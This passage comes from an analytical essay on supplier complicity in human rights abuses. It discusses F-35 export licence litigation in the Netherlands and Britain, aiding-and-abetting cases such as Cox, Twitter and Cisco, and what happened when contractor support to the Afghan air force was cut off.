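The dispute matters less for a company that repairs jets used in unlawful raids. The company is at least linked to the raids, so under the Guiding Principles it should use its leverage, and Wood would agree. If it is also contributing to the raids, its duty to stop comes from that contribution. Its power to stop is only a precondition, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

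The power to stop matters more if the supplier has finished contributing. The invented company that closed its service department can still lock its machine remotely. If it learns that the customer is using the machine in a massacre, it should use the lock unless this would do comparable harm to others. An otherwise identical company without a lock has no such duty, so in this case the power to stop helps create the duty.

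Wood would also ask a company that merely has leverage to accept only a modest cost, but a company that contributes to abuses may have to stop even if that puts it out of business. A duty based only on leverage would probably not have required BAE to give up its £3.2 billion Typhoon contract, but a duty to stop contributing could have.

### Does such a duty reward companies for giving up control?

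A company could avoid duties that come with power by giving up that power. It could sell machines without a remote lock, hand over ten years of spare parts at once, or sign a long contract it cannot end early. Ruggie worried that governments would exploit a duty based on influence, but companies could too.

OHCHR says that a company without leverage may still be involved in a harm, and under Principle 19 of the Guiding Principles the company should then try to gain leverage. Wood cites the philosopher Tom Sorell, who argues that a company that loses its power keeps its obligations, although it becomes less able to fulfil them. These answers work less well for a supplier that has left altogether, because it has hardly any way to gain leverage over a customer it no longer deals with.

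A company that keeps control can end up with less blame than one that leaves. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the company that left scored 0.24B for blame and the company that stayed scored 0.54B. If the company that stayed had refused to repair the jets once it learned of the raids, it would have scored only 0.09B, for its part in the original sale. Giving up control would reduce a company's blame only if it expected to go on supplying a customer it knew was doing wrong. Even then, leaving would not help if the company already expected the raids on the day of the sale, because a fully informed seller scores 0.72B.

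Companies still have a financial incentive to give up the power to stop, because a company that keeps it may one day lose money by having to use it. Contract terms can protect a company, as they did in the G4S case. The contact point thought the terms had limited what G4S could do, but it made no finding against the terms under the 2011 guidelines because G4S had agreed to them earlier. A company that signed such terms today would have a weaker excuse, since the Guiding Principles advise companies to consider human rights from the time they structure a contract.

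Companies can also have good reasons to give up control. A hospital may refuse to buy a scanner that its maker can switch off, and hackers might take over a remote lock. One way to tell an honest reason from an evasion is to ask whether the company would have given up control even if it had been sure the customer would behave well, as the scanner's maker would have. A company that gives up control only because it is afraid of having to use it already suspects what its customer will do, and should be judged on that knowledge.

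## Must a permission to supply spare parts be reviewed when the facts change?

A company that exports military parts needs its government's permission, and that permission can stay in force long after the facts behind it have changed. Most of BAE's work on Saudi jets needed no export licence, but exporting F-35 parts does require one. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza, campaigners asked Dutch and British judges to stop ministers from permitting the export of F-35 parts for Israel's air force. Both cases are about what a government may allow, not whether the companies that make or ship the parts are liable.

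### How a spare part gets to Israel

The spare parts in the F-35's shared pool are stored in regional warehouses and belong to the US government until they are fitted to a jet. WorldECR (2025), a journal on export controls, reports that there are three such warehouses, including one at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that Woensdrecht sends American parts to all the F-35's European users, and they included Israel in that group.

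Factories in several countries supply the pool. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), the High Court's judgment in the British case, describes a programme of eight partner nations in which only the United States contributes more components than Britain. Britain is the sole supplier of many critical components. Some components go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, where a new jet takes about three years to build, and others go into the spares pool. Israel is not a partner, but as a customer it can order new jets and draw on the pool.

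Any new F-35 that Israel receives will therefore contain British components. A particular spare part may not be British, but if Israel draws many spares, at least one very likely will be. Verfassungsblog's *On the "Whims of Foreign Courts"* (2025), by the Dutch law professor Galina Cornelisse, quotes an estimate that Britain makes over 15 percent of the jet's components. If 15 percent of spares were also British and Israel drew them at random, the chance of getting at least one British part would be 80 percent in ten spares (1 − 0.85¹⁰) and 96 percent in twenty.

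In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a general licence, NL009, for moving parts within the F-35 programme. *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, by Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, explains that the licence has no end date and let the warehouse at Woensdrecht send parts to Israel without a new licence for each delivery. The practical case for this is that applying for a licence for every order would make it harder to keep aircraft flying.

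But a standing licence also removes occasions when officials would have to review the risk. If the warehouse needed a licence for each delivery, an official would have to judge the risk each time, using the latest information, and refuse if it was too high. Under NL009, officials judged the risk in 2016 and had no fixed date for judging it again.

The International Court of Justice gave some weight to this difference in 2024, when Nicaragua asked it to order Germany to stop arming Israel. According to Cornelisse, the court declined to make an emergency order partly because German officials assess each licence separately and refuse it if there is a clear risk of grave war crimes. A government that relies on an open-ended licence can't say that it checks each supply in this way.

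### "Encouraged to reassess"

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the Netherlands and Britain have joined, requires a state to assess the risk of serious violations of the laws of war before it authorises an export. Under Article 7(7), a state that becomes aware of new relevant information after authorising the export is only "encouraged to reassess the authorization", after consulting the importing state if appropriate.

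The European Union's Common Position on arms exports, which binds the Netherlands but no longer binds Britain, similarly encourages governments to review licences when the facts change. But when first deciding whether to grant a licence, a government must refuse it if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment to commit or facilitate serious violations of the laws of war.

As worded, the two instruments are strict about new licences but lenient about existing ones. That leniency is tolerable for a licence covering one shipment that leaves within months, since little is likely to change before then, but it is harder to defend for a licence that never expires.

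### The Dutch case

After 7 October, Israel's military asked for more parts, and Dutch customs asked the government whether it wanted to review the permit. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that the government declined because it could not establish from current information that Israeli F-35s were involved in serious violations. That is much harder to establish than a clear risk, which does not require proof that a particular jet has already taken part in an unlawful raid.

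The government had done a kind of review, and nearly all of the litigation that followed was about it. Article 8 of NL009 allows the minister to block the licence's use on foreign policy or security grounds. The minister considered whether any such grounds applied and decided that none did.

Three organisations, Oxfam Novib, Pax and The Rights Forum, sued in November 2023 and lost the next month. On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague reversed that decision. JURIST's *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts* (2024) reports that the court found a clear risk because Israel was paying too little attention to what its attacks did to civilians. The court gave the government seven days to stop deliveries.

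The Dutch government complied with the judgment while appealing it. It changed its licences so that nobody could use them to send F-35 parts to Israel. In *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024), it argued that foreign policy was for the State to decide and that the judges had taken too little account of this.

The Dutch government may also have looked for a way round the order. Joop's *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024), a hostile article on an opinion site, relays a report by the public broadcaster NOS, which had seen secret documents. According to NOS, the defence ministry had asked the foreign ministry to have diplomats consider how other countries could supply the parts instead.

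In November 2024 the Procurator General, the Supreme Court's independent legal adviser, recommended upholding the order. In his view, the government had been *obliged* to reassess the licence once new information pointed to a clear risk. He relied on the purpose of the treaty and the Common Position, and on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the conventions and to "ensure respect for" them.

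The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) disagreed with him on 3 October 2025. According to the court's own English summary, a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but does not have to. If the minister does reassess it, the criteria of the treaty and the Common Position apply in full. A minister who then finds a clear risk may no longer allow the licence to be used, whatever the diplomatic consequences.

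The judges also accepted that the three organisations could rely on these rules in court, because the rules exist partly to protect individual civilians. But they held that the Court of Appeal should have left the minister to judge the risk, because ministers may have secret information and political considerations that judges lack. A court should send the decision back to the minister and review the result with restraint. The minister got six weeks to reassess the licence by the right test, and the ban stayed in place meanwhile.

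The court's conclusion that there is no duty to reassess is hard to fault on the wording, since "encouraged" does not normally mean "obliged". *A Judicial Compromise* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by Joop Voetelink and Marten Zwanenburg, criticises the judges for paying much less attention to the purpose of the two instruments than to their wording, and for not explicitly considering Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. The EU's court usually gives great weight to a rule's purpose. The criticism seems strongest for licences like NL009, because a rule against arming war criminals does little good if a permission granted in peacetime can stay valid through any number of later wars. Voetelink and Zwanenburg agree with the Supreme Court that judges should only ask whether the minister could reasonably have reached the decision.

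### A reason not to look

The ruling gives a minister who wants deliveries to continue, and suspects that a review would find a clear risk, a legal reason not to hold one. The treaty does not require the minister to reopen a licence, but a minister who does so and finds a clear risk has to stop the exports. The State's lawyers had already tried to use this, telling the Supreme Court that the minister had reassessed the licence in 2023 voluntarily, without being required to.

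This is ethically backwards, because on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, refusing to look does not excuse a supplier. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, a supplier should also reassess risks when conditions change, even if its licence is still valid. If nobody has reviewed a company's licence since 2016, the company can't infer from it that its government has considered the present war.

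In practice, though, ministers may find it hard to avoid a review. Customs officials, members of parliament or journalists will raise the question, and almost any considered answer could amount to a reassessment. The Dutch government seems to have made a reassessment this way in 2023 without intending to.

Ministers can also choose to review a licence they have already granted. In the summer of 2025 the Dutch foreign ministry reviewed three licences for naval ship components bound for Israel and withdrew them because of the worsening situation in Gaza and the "risk of undesirable end use". The foreign minister called this step "unique", according to DutchNews.nl's *Netherlands withdraws three navy export licences to Israel* (2025). If it was unique, voluntary reviews that end in a withdrawal are rare, and merely encouraging reviews has not achieved much.

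### What the Dutch decided next

Three days after the Supreme Court's ruling, ministers told parliament that deliveries were unlikely to resume. In their letter, part of the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025) series on arms export policy, they accepted that the new assessment could not consider broader foreign-policy interests. They still worried that other F-35 countries might see the Netherlands as a less reliable partner. Marco Rubio, then a US senator, had written in response to the 2024 order that American "military abilities shouldn't be subjected to whims of foreign courts."

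Israel and Hamas agreed a ceasefire on 10 October, so the facts changed again before the reassessment was finished. On 14 November ministers reported the result in another letter in the *Wapenexportbeleid* series. They thought one month was too short to tell whether the ceasefire would last. They kept the ban on deliveries to Israel and promised another reassessment within six months. The Brussels Times' *Netherlands puts sale of F-35 parts to Israel on hold* described this as a six-month hold, though no parts had been allowed to go directly from the Netherlands to Israel since February 2024.

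The Dutch government reassessed the ban again in mid-May 2026 and kept it. It promised another reassessment within six months, according to its report to parliament on an EU trade meeting, *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026). In effect, a licence with no end date now comes up for renewal every six months, although the Supreme Court had said that no such review was compulsory.

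Outsiders cannot check these reviews. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD)* (2025), a member of parliament asked to see how the government had applied each of the EU criteria. Ministers refused because the assessment contained information that could damage relations with other countries. If judges must defer to ministers and parliament sees only the outcome, it would be difficult to catch a minister who applied the criteria badly.

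The ban may also have had little effect on Israel's jets. Dutch government lawyers said it hardly mattered in practice because the United States delivers the parts anyway, according to JNS's *Dutch court orders government to reconsider F-35 parts ban on Israel*, which cites the Associated Press. The lawyers were arguing against the ban, so they had a reason to play down its effect. But their claim is plausible, since the United States owns the parts and Woensdrecht is only one of three warehouses.

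### Britain finds a clear risk and exempts the pool

British ministers reviewed their licences and found a clear risk. On 2 September 2024 the government suspended about 30 licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because the foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war there. But it exempted F-35 components unless they could be identified as going to Israel, so suppliers could continue to send parts to the shared pool.

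The defence secretary had advised that Britain could not cut off Israel's supply of parts without affecting the whole F-35 programme. He wrote that suspending supplies to every F-35 country would have a "profound and immediate impact" on international peace and security and undermine American confidence in Britain. European air forces rely on F-35s to deter Russia, and without enough of them NATO might struggle to control the air in a war.

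Britain's licensing criteria are guidance that ministers issue under an act of Parliament. Under them, the government will not grant a licence where there is a clear risk of serious violations, which sounds as strict as the EU rule. But when the government introduced the criteria, it reserved the right to announce special measures for specific cases, and it used that right for the F-35.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption, with Oxfam, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch intervening in the case. Its lawyers made several arguments:

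- The exemption broke Britain's duties under the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention, and under customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A lawyer for Al-Haq told the International Bar Association, in *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, that this was the heart of the case.
- It went beyond the minister's powers, because it created a significant risk of facilitating crimes under British law.
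- It was irrational, because Britain could simply have told the pool's operators not to give British parts to Israel.
- Ministers had studied the dangers of suspending supplies closely, but made no attempt to assess how many violations the parts might facilitate, or how grave they might be.

On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused to let Al-Haq's claim go ahead, mainly on constitutional grounds. British courts generally can't apply a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law, and the judges found that it hadn't done so for the treaties Al-Haq relied on. They also thought the extent of a state's duty to make other states obey the Geneva Conventions was disputed. In their view, decisions this important to national security belonged to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

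On the pool, the judges said that the F-35 programme "is simply not designed to enable any of the Participants to make unilateral decisions" (quoted in Cornelisse). An instruction to keep British parts out of Israeli jets would need the agreement of all the partners, and the minister had reasonably concluded that there was "no realistic possibility" of getting it. Britain therefore faced a "blunt choice" (the judges, quoted in The Independent) between accepting that some of its parts might reach Israel and no longer supplying the programme at all.

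Some of the evidence for this is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Britain tried to persuade its partners, or how hard. The judges decided only that the minister's conclusion was reasonable.

On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal in London refused Al-Haq permission to appeal. According to the press summary of *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), the court rejected two of the three grounds because the minister had not claimed to apply the licensing criteria to the exemption, so it was not arguable that he had gone wrong on those grounds. Openly making an exception seems to have protected him better in court than claiming that the exports met the criteria would have.

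Domestic law therefore determines whether a government is bound by its own review. A Dutch minister who finds a clear risk has to stop the exports. British ministers found a clear risk but announced an exception and kept supplying the pool.

### Who in the chain can refuse Israel?

The Dutch could remove Israel from a licence and leave the other destinations in place because the warehouse at Woensdrecht was sending parts specifically to Israel. This was not possible for British factories, which supply the pool without knowing where each part will end up.

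Dutch factories are in the same position as British ones, and the Dutch ban does not cover them. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer in December 2025 that when parts go to another partner country, it is unclear which air force will end up with them, and that years may pass before they are delivered in a new jet. If the final user is unknown and the parts go to a producer in an allied country, Dutch officials assess the risk in that country instead. Cornelisse thinks this breaks the Common Position, which requires reliable knowledge of how the buyer will use the goods. The practice also makes a licence easier to get when the supplier can say less about the final user.

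| Position in the chain | Does it know that a part is going to Israel? | Can it refuse Israel alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse that ships to Israel | Yes | Yes, as the Dutch did in 2024 |
| Factory that supplies the spares pool | No | Only if all the partner nations agree |
| Factory that supplies an assembly line | Often not, and delivery may be years away | Only if all the partner nations agree |
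| US government, which owns the pooled parts | Presumably | Probably, though it has shown no wish to |

Britain could still have stopped supplying parts, but only to every F-35 operator at once. As the sole supplier of many critical components, it could presumably have grounded a large part of the world's F-35s in time, including Israel's, which is far more than the warehouse at Woensdrecht could do. But this power gave Britain little leverage over Israel, because using it would have hurt Britain's own air force and its allies, so nobody was likely to believe a threat to use it.

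Cornelisse objects that the programme could physically exclude Israel, but some of the partners don't want it to. In her view, a state that joins others in a wrongful act can't excuse itself by saying that they refused to change their minds. She also thinks the High Court conflated two duties. How much a state must do to stop *another* state's crimes is open to debate, but its duty not to help by supplying the weapons is much clearer.

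She is right that the obstacle is an agreement between governments, and that Britain chose to enter it. The defence secretary's advice relied on an unpublished 2021 memorandum between Britain and the United States. By then the Dutch licence had allowed deliveries to Israel for five years, so Britain could have foreseen that its parts would go there. Britain probably joined because pooling makes a shared fleet cheaper and easier to maintain, even if every customer behaves well, rather than to avoid having to refuse anyone. That makes the arrangement look less like an evasion, but Britain still gave up its ability to refuse an individual customer.

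The exemption might still be justified if withdrawing from the programme would have left much of Europe poorly defended. Britain may then have been right to keep supplying the pool, just as an aid agency can be right to stay in a camp that killers control. But it would still have contributed to any unlawful raids its parts made possible, and it knew more about that risk than most suppliers do, because its own foreign secretary had identified it. A government in that position should at least work out how much harm it is accepting. Al-Haq's complaint that ministers never tried to do this is a good moral criticism, although it failed in court.

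Companies can lose the power to refuse a particular customer in the same way, by selling through a distributor or into a shared stock. A supplier that wants to keep that power has to write it into the agreement before joining, because adding it later will require the consent of partners who may not object to the customer.

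## Can a company be liable for continuing to serve a known wrongdoer?

The F-35 cases were about what governments may permit. Victims can also try to sue the supplier, usually by claiming that it *aided and abetted* its customer's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting is the closest legal concept to complicity. A court that accepts the claim can order the company to pay damages, and a criminal court can send the people who ran it to prison.

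### What aiding and abetting requires

A supplier aids and abets a wrong if its help has a substantial effect on the wrong and it gives that help with a guilty state of mind. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit traced both requirements through the war crimes trials of the past eighty years.

The help can be something that would be legal in other circumstances. After the Second World War, a British court convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy of selling Zyklon B, a delousing agent, to the SS, knowing that it would be used to kill people. Another post-war tribunal acquitted men who had also sold poison gas to German security forces, because the evidence did not show that they knew what it was for.

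Courts add up everything a defendant contributed instead of asking whether each act had a substantial effect, so a company that makes hundreds of repairs can't defend itself by arguing that each one had little effect. The earlier arithmetic about aircraft-days suggests that the courts' approach is right.

Courts agree less about the state of mind required. Most international tribunals have required only *knowledge*. The helper must know that its acts will assist a crime, or be aware that they very likely will, but doesn't need to know exactly which crime. If abuses are common knowledge, a court may conclude that the helper knew about them. Other courts require *purpose*, meaning that the helper acted in order to bring the crime about. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court uses the word "purpose", and two American appeals courts adopted that test before the Ninth Circuit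 chose knowledge.

Most suppliers just want to be paid, so a strict purpose test would let nearly all of them off. But it isn't clear how strict the test is. Elsewhere the same treaty says that people intend a result if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If "purpose" has that meaning, the purpose test differs little from the knowledge test.

### An internet provider and 163,148 notices

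Cox Communications, an American internet provider, had about six million subscribers, some of whom used their connections to copy music illegally. Sony and other record companies hired a firm to trace the copying. Over about two years, the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used for illegal copying.

The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) records both sides' accounts of how Cox responded to notices of copying. Cox said that it sent a warning after the second notice, suspended service after further ones, and considered ending it after thirteen. Sony replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the copying it was told about. Both sets of figures could be right, since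 most people may well stop after a warning.

A jury ordered Cox to pay the record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each. An appeals court set the award aside and ordered damages recalculated, but it agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the copying. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that lower courts at the time held companies liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Supplying a connection to a known infringer seemed to meet that test.

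On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox, which left nothing of the verdict. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of the nine judges that a provider is liable only if it *intended* customers to use its service for infringement. Copyright owners can prove this in two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get free music. The file-sharing company Grokster lost a case in 2005 for doing roughly this.
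- The provider tailored its service to infringement. The court takes this to mean that the service has no substantial lawful use.

Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged copying and people use the internet for many lawful things. Knowing about the copying and doing too little to prevent it was not enough to make Cox liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third way to hold a provider liable. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but she argued that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, the law may treat them as intending to help even if they hoped nobody would be hurt.

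In her view Cox did not know enough for that. A notice identified a connection, but Cox could not tell from it whether the culprit was the subscriber, a teenager in the house or a neighbour with the password. Some of the connections served whole universities or hospitals, and others belonged to small internet providers with thousands of customers of their own.

She objected that the majority's rule applies even when there is no such doubt about a customer. Under that rule, she wrote, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website contains only pirated material, or take on a customer who admits that his last provider cut him off after years of piracy.

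For a supplier with one large customer, this disagreement matters more than the result. BAE knows which air force it works for, so it couldn't defend itself by claiming the same gap in knowledge as Cox. But it might not know which jets would fly unlawful raids, or when, and a court following Sotomayor would have to decide how much that mattered.

Under copyright law's rule of *vicarious liability*, a company can also be liable for infringement it didn't know about, but only if it had the right and ability to stop the infringement and also profited directly from it. The jury found against Cox on this ground too, but the appeals court overturned that finding because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online. The Supreme Court declined to review the question.

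### Platforms and gun makers

Sotomayor drew on two recent cases outside copyright. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued several social media companies. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms recommended its posts, and that they removed far too few of its accounts.

The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It held that aiders and abettors must consciously and culpably take part in a wrong to help it succeed. The family had not alleged that ISIS got any special treatment, and the connection between running the platforms and this particular attack was too remote. The companies were at most indifferent to what ISIS did with services open to almost everyone.

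In 2025 the court rejected a similar claim by Mexico against American gun makers whose weapons had reached drug cartels. The judges had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the makers knew this. But the makers sold to distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not pointed to particular illegal sales or shown that the makers could find out which dealers were supplying the cartels. A factory that sends parts into the shared F-35 pool could argue much the same.

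Under these cases, a company may still be liable even if it provides a standard service. Sotomayor notes that the *Twitter* judgment left room for claims based on "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". But a claimant who can't identify a specific wrong that the company helped with has to prove a great deal about its conduct as a whole.

### Computers for apartheid

Victims of apartheid sued IBM over much more specific help. They alleged that it had supplied the South African government with computers, software, training and technical support, and had designed some of the software to produce identity documents. The government was stripping black South Africans of their citizenship and needed records to decide who would lose it.

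In 2009 a federal court in New York held that these allegations, if true, described help with a substantial effect. The Ninth Circuit later relied on that decision. The plaintiffs alleged that IBM's equipment had generated the records the government used to take away people's citizenship, which matters because it goes beyond selling computers to a racist government.

In 2015 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, partly because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM's *purpose* was to strip anyone of citizenship. Under a knowledge test, the court might have decided that point differently.

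### What Cisco allegedly did for China

The Chinese government banned Falun Gong, a religious movement, in 1999 and began to arrest and torture its followers. In 2011 a group of followers and their relatives sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment. They said the company had helped build and run the "Golden Shield", a national surveillance system that the police used to find followers.

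According to the complaint, Cisco was involved from the design of the system, when its engineers studied how Falun Gong followers behaved online and built a library of "signatures", or patterns of activity, to identify them. The system connected databases across the country so that the police could follow a believer from first detection through interrogation to surveillance after release. Several plaintiffs said that interrogators had used information from the system, including details about their families, to pressure them to give up their beliefs.

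The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco supported the network for years. They said that staff in California maintained and tested it, and that Cisco trained police officers and agents of the Communist Party office in charge of suppressing Falun Gong. They also said Cisco regularly added Falun Gong signatures to its security upgrades, which would have detected believers much as antivirus updates detect viruses. Shareholders put forward resolutions about such abuses in seven years between 2002 and 2010, so if the complaint is right, Cisco had many chances to reconsider.

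No court has tested these allegations at a trial. An Associated Press (AP) investigation found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state, according to an AP report on the WSOC-TV website. That makes the complaint more believable in general, but it doesn't prove what Cisco's engineers knew or did.

Cisco argued that the police could have used its tools lawfully. The Ninth Circuit replied in 2023 that the help should be judged by its actual effect, and that a system with some legitimate uses can still make persecution much easier. EFF, an American digital-rights group, called this a critical point because companies often use the same defence. The judges also gave weight to China's inability to build an equivalent system by itself at the time.

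Cisco also pointed out that American export rules did not forbid such sales. The judges did not think this protected Cisco, much as a valid licence doesn't settle whether an arms company should deliver. They let the case continue on the basis that Cisco had allegedly helped knowingly, and added that the allegations would probably also pass a purpose test.

### Why the Supreme Court stopped the case

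The Supreme Court ended the claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026, by six votes to three, for reasons that had little to do with surveillance. Most of the plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over violations of international law but does not list the violations. In 2004 the Court had said that judges could recognise a few new kinds of claim themselves, if they were very cautious.

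Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that judges can't create new kinds of lawsuit, because that is a job for Congress and because judging what foreign governments have done can damage American foreign policy. The court left in place three claims that the lawmakers of 1789 probably had in mind: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Since judges can't create a claim for torture, they also can't create one for helping with it.

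One plaintiff, an American citizen, sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law that makes liable anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The court held that the law does not cover people who only help a torturer. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, a law firm's summary, notes that only Sotomayor dissented on this point.

The judges never decided whether Cisco's help had a substantial effect or what Cisco knew, because at that stage of a case courts assume the allegations are true and ask whether the law would provide a remedy. Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises aiding and abetting.

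Suppliers probably gain the most from the ruling. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) says that virtually all the claims against companies under the 1789 law accused them of helping someone else. But the ruling also applies beyond suppliers. CACI (2026), an American contractor sued by former Abu Ghraib prisoners over torture there, was already arguing in July that the ruling defeats the claims against it too.

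The loss to victims is harder to measure. A study cited in the dissent counted about 300 lawsuits under this law up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. The majority noted that many others had ended in large settlements. Companies now have less reason to settle. Victims may still be able to use other federal or state laws if enough of the conduct or injury happened in the United States, as Wang (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*, written for the group Human Rights in China. Congress could also pass a law that expressly allows such claims.

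### Supplying an army that commits crimes

Aircraft maintenance lies somewhere between providing an internet connection and building a system to find Falun Gong followers. It is closer to what Momčilo Perišić did as head of the Yugoslav army for much of the war in Bosnia. His army kept supplying the Bosnian Serb army with weapons, ammunition, fuel and officers while the Bosnian Serbs besieged Sarajevo and then massacred thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica. A United Nations tribunal sentenced him to 27 years in prison in 2011.

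In February 2013 the tribunal's appeals judges acquitted Perišić. They held that someone who helps is guilty only if the help is "specifically directed" towards the crimes. Perišić had supported the Bosnian Serbs' general war effort, which included lawful acts as well as crimes.

Other judges soon rejected the specific direction test. In September 2013 an international court for Sierra Leone declined to follow it and upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia. Taylor had given rebels arms, fighters, satellite phones and radio operators over a long period. He also provided a guesthouse that they used for peace talks and for moving weapons. The court called his communications and logistics support "sustained and significant". In January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals judges "unequivocally" rejected the test in another case. They rejected it again a year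 later, but Perišić's acquittal stood.

The specific direction test had a sensible aim. Governments often arm allies who are fighting lawful wars, and some soldiers in almost any army commit crimes. If that made every such government guilty, hardly anyone could help a country defend itself. But the test gives the most protection to suppliers whose help is the most general, even when they know the customer is using much of it for atrocities. Requiring both knowledge and a substantial effect on the crime already protects a supplier whose ally commits an occasional, unexpected crime.

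The table applies each test to a hypothetical company that services an air force's jets and knows that the air force regularly uses them to bomb civilians unlawfully. The air force also flies the same jets on lawful patrols.

| Test | What a claimant would have to show | Would the company be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A substantial effect on the raids, and awareness of it | Probably |
| Purpose, read strictly | That it also wanted to help the raids | Probably not |
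| Specific direction | That it aimed its help at the unlawful raids | Probably not |
| The copyright rule in *Cox* | That it encouraged the raids, or that its service had no substantial lawful use | No |

The last row is only an analogy, since *Cox* is a copyright case and doesn't govern war crimes. Still, a company could do the same work with the same knowledge and be liable in one court but not in another.

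### General service and tailored support

Lawyers use "tailored" in more than one sense. In *Cox*, it describes a service with hardly any lawful use. The Golden Shield might not have met that definition, because the police could also use it against ordinary criminals. The plaintiffs who sued Cisco and IBM used the word to mean that the company had adapted its product to help with the wrong, whatever else the product could do. The second meaning is more useful for judging suppliers, because very few products can be used only for wrongdoing.

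A supplier can also tailor a service to a customer without tailoring it to the customer's wrongdoing. BAE customised its work for the Saudi air force, but changing an engine is the same job whether the jet will next fly a patrol or an unlawful raid. An upgrade that adds new Falun Gong signatures is different because its function is to find more members of the group the police are persecuting.

So a court placing a supplier between these extremes would ask whether the customer got anything that others didn't, whether the supplier designed what it supplied with the wrongdoing in mind, and whether it knew which customer was responsible. Cox offered everyone the same connection and couldn't identify the culprits, whereas Cisco allegedly designed special features for a police force whose aims it knew.

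Ongoing support doesn't turn a general service into a tailored one, and a one-off seller can tailor its product too. Cisco's original design would have been damning even if the company had provided no support afterwards. But a supplier that keeps supporting its product will get more requests for adjustments. If a maintenance company starts scheduling overhauls around a bombing campaign, or modifies jets to carry a weapon that the air force is using on towns, it has moved towards tailored support without signing a new contract.

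### When no court can hold the supplier liable

Cox and Cisco won in the Supreme Court within three months of each other, but their moral positions are very different. Some of the court's reasons for protecting Cox are also moral reasons. Cox did not know who was copying the music, and cutting off a hospital or a family because of one person's downloads would have hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Copying songs is also a far less serious wrong than torture. Cox may still deserve some criticism, though probably not very much, if its staff ignored notices to protect its income, as Sony alleged.

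The reasons that protected Cisco concern whether judges or Congress should create new lawsuits, not whether it is right for an engineer to send the police another batch of signatures. If the allegations are true, Cisco made an important contribution to terrible abuses for years, with good information about what they were. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that would make it gravely complicit even if it only wanted the money.

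If liability depends on knowing about specific wrongs, a company's lawyers may advise it not to find out about them, though following that advice would not make the company any less to blame. A supplier that learns the victims can't sue it faces less legal risk, but it knows no more about what its customer is doing, and it still has to decide whether to send the next upgrade.

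## What happens when support is cut off?

A supplier deciding whether to send the next upgrade will want to know what refusing would achieve. It is easy to claim that a competitor would step in but hard to check in advance, so the best evidence comes from customers who lost a supplier. The main questions in each case are how soon and how far the customer's capability fell, who replaced the lost support, and who else was harmed.

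### The Afghan air force loses its contractors

In January 2021, the American-led command that advised the Afghan air force forecast that, without contractors, none of the force's aircraft types would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. Later that year, the United States withdrew its troops from Afghanistan, along with most of the contractors who maintained the aircraft.

The number of contractors fell from 409 in April to 101 in June, excluding those who worked on Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, according to SIGAR (2021), the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. SIGAR's readiness rate, the share of a fleet available to fly, was 77 percent for Black Hawk helicopters in April and May and 39 percent in June. For the AC-208, a small armed plane, it fell from 93 to 63 percent. Readiness fell in June for five of the seven aircraft types.

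The Black Hawk fleet therefore lost half its readiness in about a month. That is slower than in the invented example of the 72 aircraft, whose availability halved every fortnight, and much slower than the former BAE employee's forecast that every Saudi jet would stop flying within 7 to 14 days. But more than a quarter of the Black Hawk contractors were still at work during that month, and readiness might have fallen faster if all of them had left.

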